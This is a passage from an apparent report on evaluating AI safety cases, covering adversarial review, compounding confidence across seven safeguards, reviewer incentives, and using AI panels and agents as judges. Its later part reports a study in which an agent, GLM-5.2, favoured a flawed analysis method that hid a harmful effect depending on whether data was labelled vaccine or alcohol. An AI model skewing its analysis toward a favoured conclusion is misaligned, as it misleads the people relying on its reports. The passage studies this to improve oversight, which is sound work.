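One proposal is to have other people look for flaws in the developer's argument, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. The proposal does not assume that the team will become impartial. The challengers will be biased in the opposite direction, and the two sets of biases are meant to offset each other, as a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's do. The evidence offered for this is thin. The main example is an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. One person involved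 partly credited the discovery to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how sure a developer must be of each part of its argument. They took a small piece of a safety case, which claimed that the company could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This piece had seven components, all of them necessary. If the components are independent and the developer has the same confidence *p* in each, its confidence in the whole is

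*p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* = *p*⁷

For confidence in the whole to reach 95 per cent, *p* must be about 99.3 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent, confidence in the whole is 48 per cent.

People tend to underestimate how fast confidence falls in such a chain. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 per cent were red, or on drawing at least one in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red. They consistently preferred the first bet, although it wins 48 per cent of the time and the second 52 per cent. A board told that each of seven safeguards is 90 per cent reliable may likewise overestimate the chance that all seven will work, even if it has no wish to release the model.

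The figure of 99.3 per cent assumes that the components are independent. One team with one budget might be responsible for all seven, so they could succeed or fail together. With 99.3 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole could then be anywhere between about 95 and 99.3 per cent. A second, independent argument for the same claim would also help. If either argument is enough and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99 per cent. Each extra step in an argument lowers total confidence, so a careful argument with many steps can look weaker than a careless one with few. A developer judged only on the total would have a reason to leave steps out.

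### The price of a challenge, and the challengers' motives

A safety case can cause far more delay than the other methods. In Barrett and colleagues' procedure, the case remains incomplete until the developer has answered every objection or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. They suggest starting with objections that are quick to investigate and likely to be right, so that the developer finds any fatal flaw early.

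The delay can be worthwhile for society but not for the developer if a flaw would also harm other people. Suppose an outside review is as good at catching flaws as the extra tests in the report's opening example, which were worth $2.5 million to the developer. If the review took three weeks at $1 million a week, it would cost the developer $3 million, and the developer would be right to refuse it on financial grounds. But if the flaw would cost other people as much as it would cost the developer, the review would be worth $5 million in total, and refusing it would harm society. Training in better judgement would not solve that problem, because the developer had already judged the risk correctly.

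Outside reviewers have motives too. Someone known for exposing dangerous products gains from finding another, and that bias would offset the developer's. A firm that depends on developers for contracts gains from being agreeable, which would add to the developer's bias. Suppose the evidence makes a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous, but the developer's bias triples the odds that it is safe, raising the apparent chance of safety from 50 to 75 per cent. A hostile reviewer who halves the developer's odds lowers that chance to 60 per cent, while a friendly one who multiplies them by 1.2 raises it to 78 per cent.

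It therefore matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, and who can publish the result. METR found faults in Anthropic's staff survey, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. A reviewer who objects to everything is not much use, so a developer or regulator should record how many of each reviewer's objections turn out to be right.

### Handing the assessment to AI

An AI might seem a better judge because it has no shares in the company and no career to protect. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities, received the others' answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The panel was better calibrated than the forecasting website Metaculus on 100 questions about events after the model's training.

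When the researchers asked the panel about weaknesses in a safety case, it estimated a 66 per cent chance that evaluators would bias their tests under pressure. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this consistency does not show that the answers are accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its errors, so they may be little more accurate than a single copy.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested more directly whether AI agents judge evidence impartially. In 1,800 runs, four agents analysed invented data on medicine, elections and military conflict. Yang kept the numbers the same and changed only what they supposedly described. In the medical task, the agents had to say whether alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X", depending on the label, caused throat cancer. The data did contain a harmful effect, which the agent GLM-5.2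 found in every run labelled alcohol but in only 12 per cent of those labelled vaccine.

This difference alone is not necessarily a bias, because the agents had reason to doubt that vaccines cause cancer. Yang therefore looked at how the agents reached their answers. One flawed method of analysis hid the harm, and GLM-5.2 preferred it in 72 per cent of vaccine runs and 40 per cent of alcohol runs. Yang then changed the data so that there was no harm but the same method falsely suggested some. GLM-5.2 now preferred it in none of the vaccine runs and 20 per cent of the alcohol runs. A belief about which method suits vaccines cannot easily explain this reversal, because the agent's preference changed with the answer the method gave.

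Yang calls this "suggestive evidence" of motivated reasoning. It may be closer to confirmation bias, because nothing showed that the agents wanted their beliefs to be true. The agents also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed method in either version of the medical task, and its yes-or-no conclusions depended on the label only in the election task. An AI judge can therefore be biased without a stake in the answer, though better design may reduce the problem.

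Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccine results. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also explained which measurements came after the exposure. A developer could also remove its own name from test results before an agent reads them, although Yang did not ask the agents to judge an AI's safety.

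An agent may finish its analysis much sooner than a human reviewer. But Yang recommends that people check both the agent's conclusion and how it reached it, which would use up some of the time saved.
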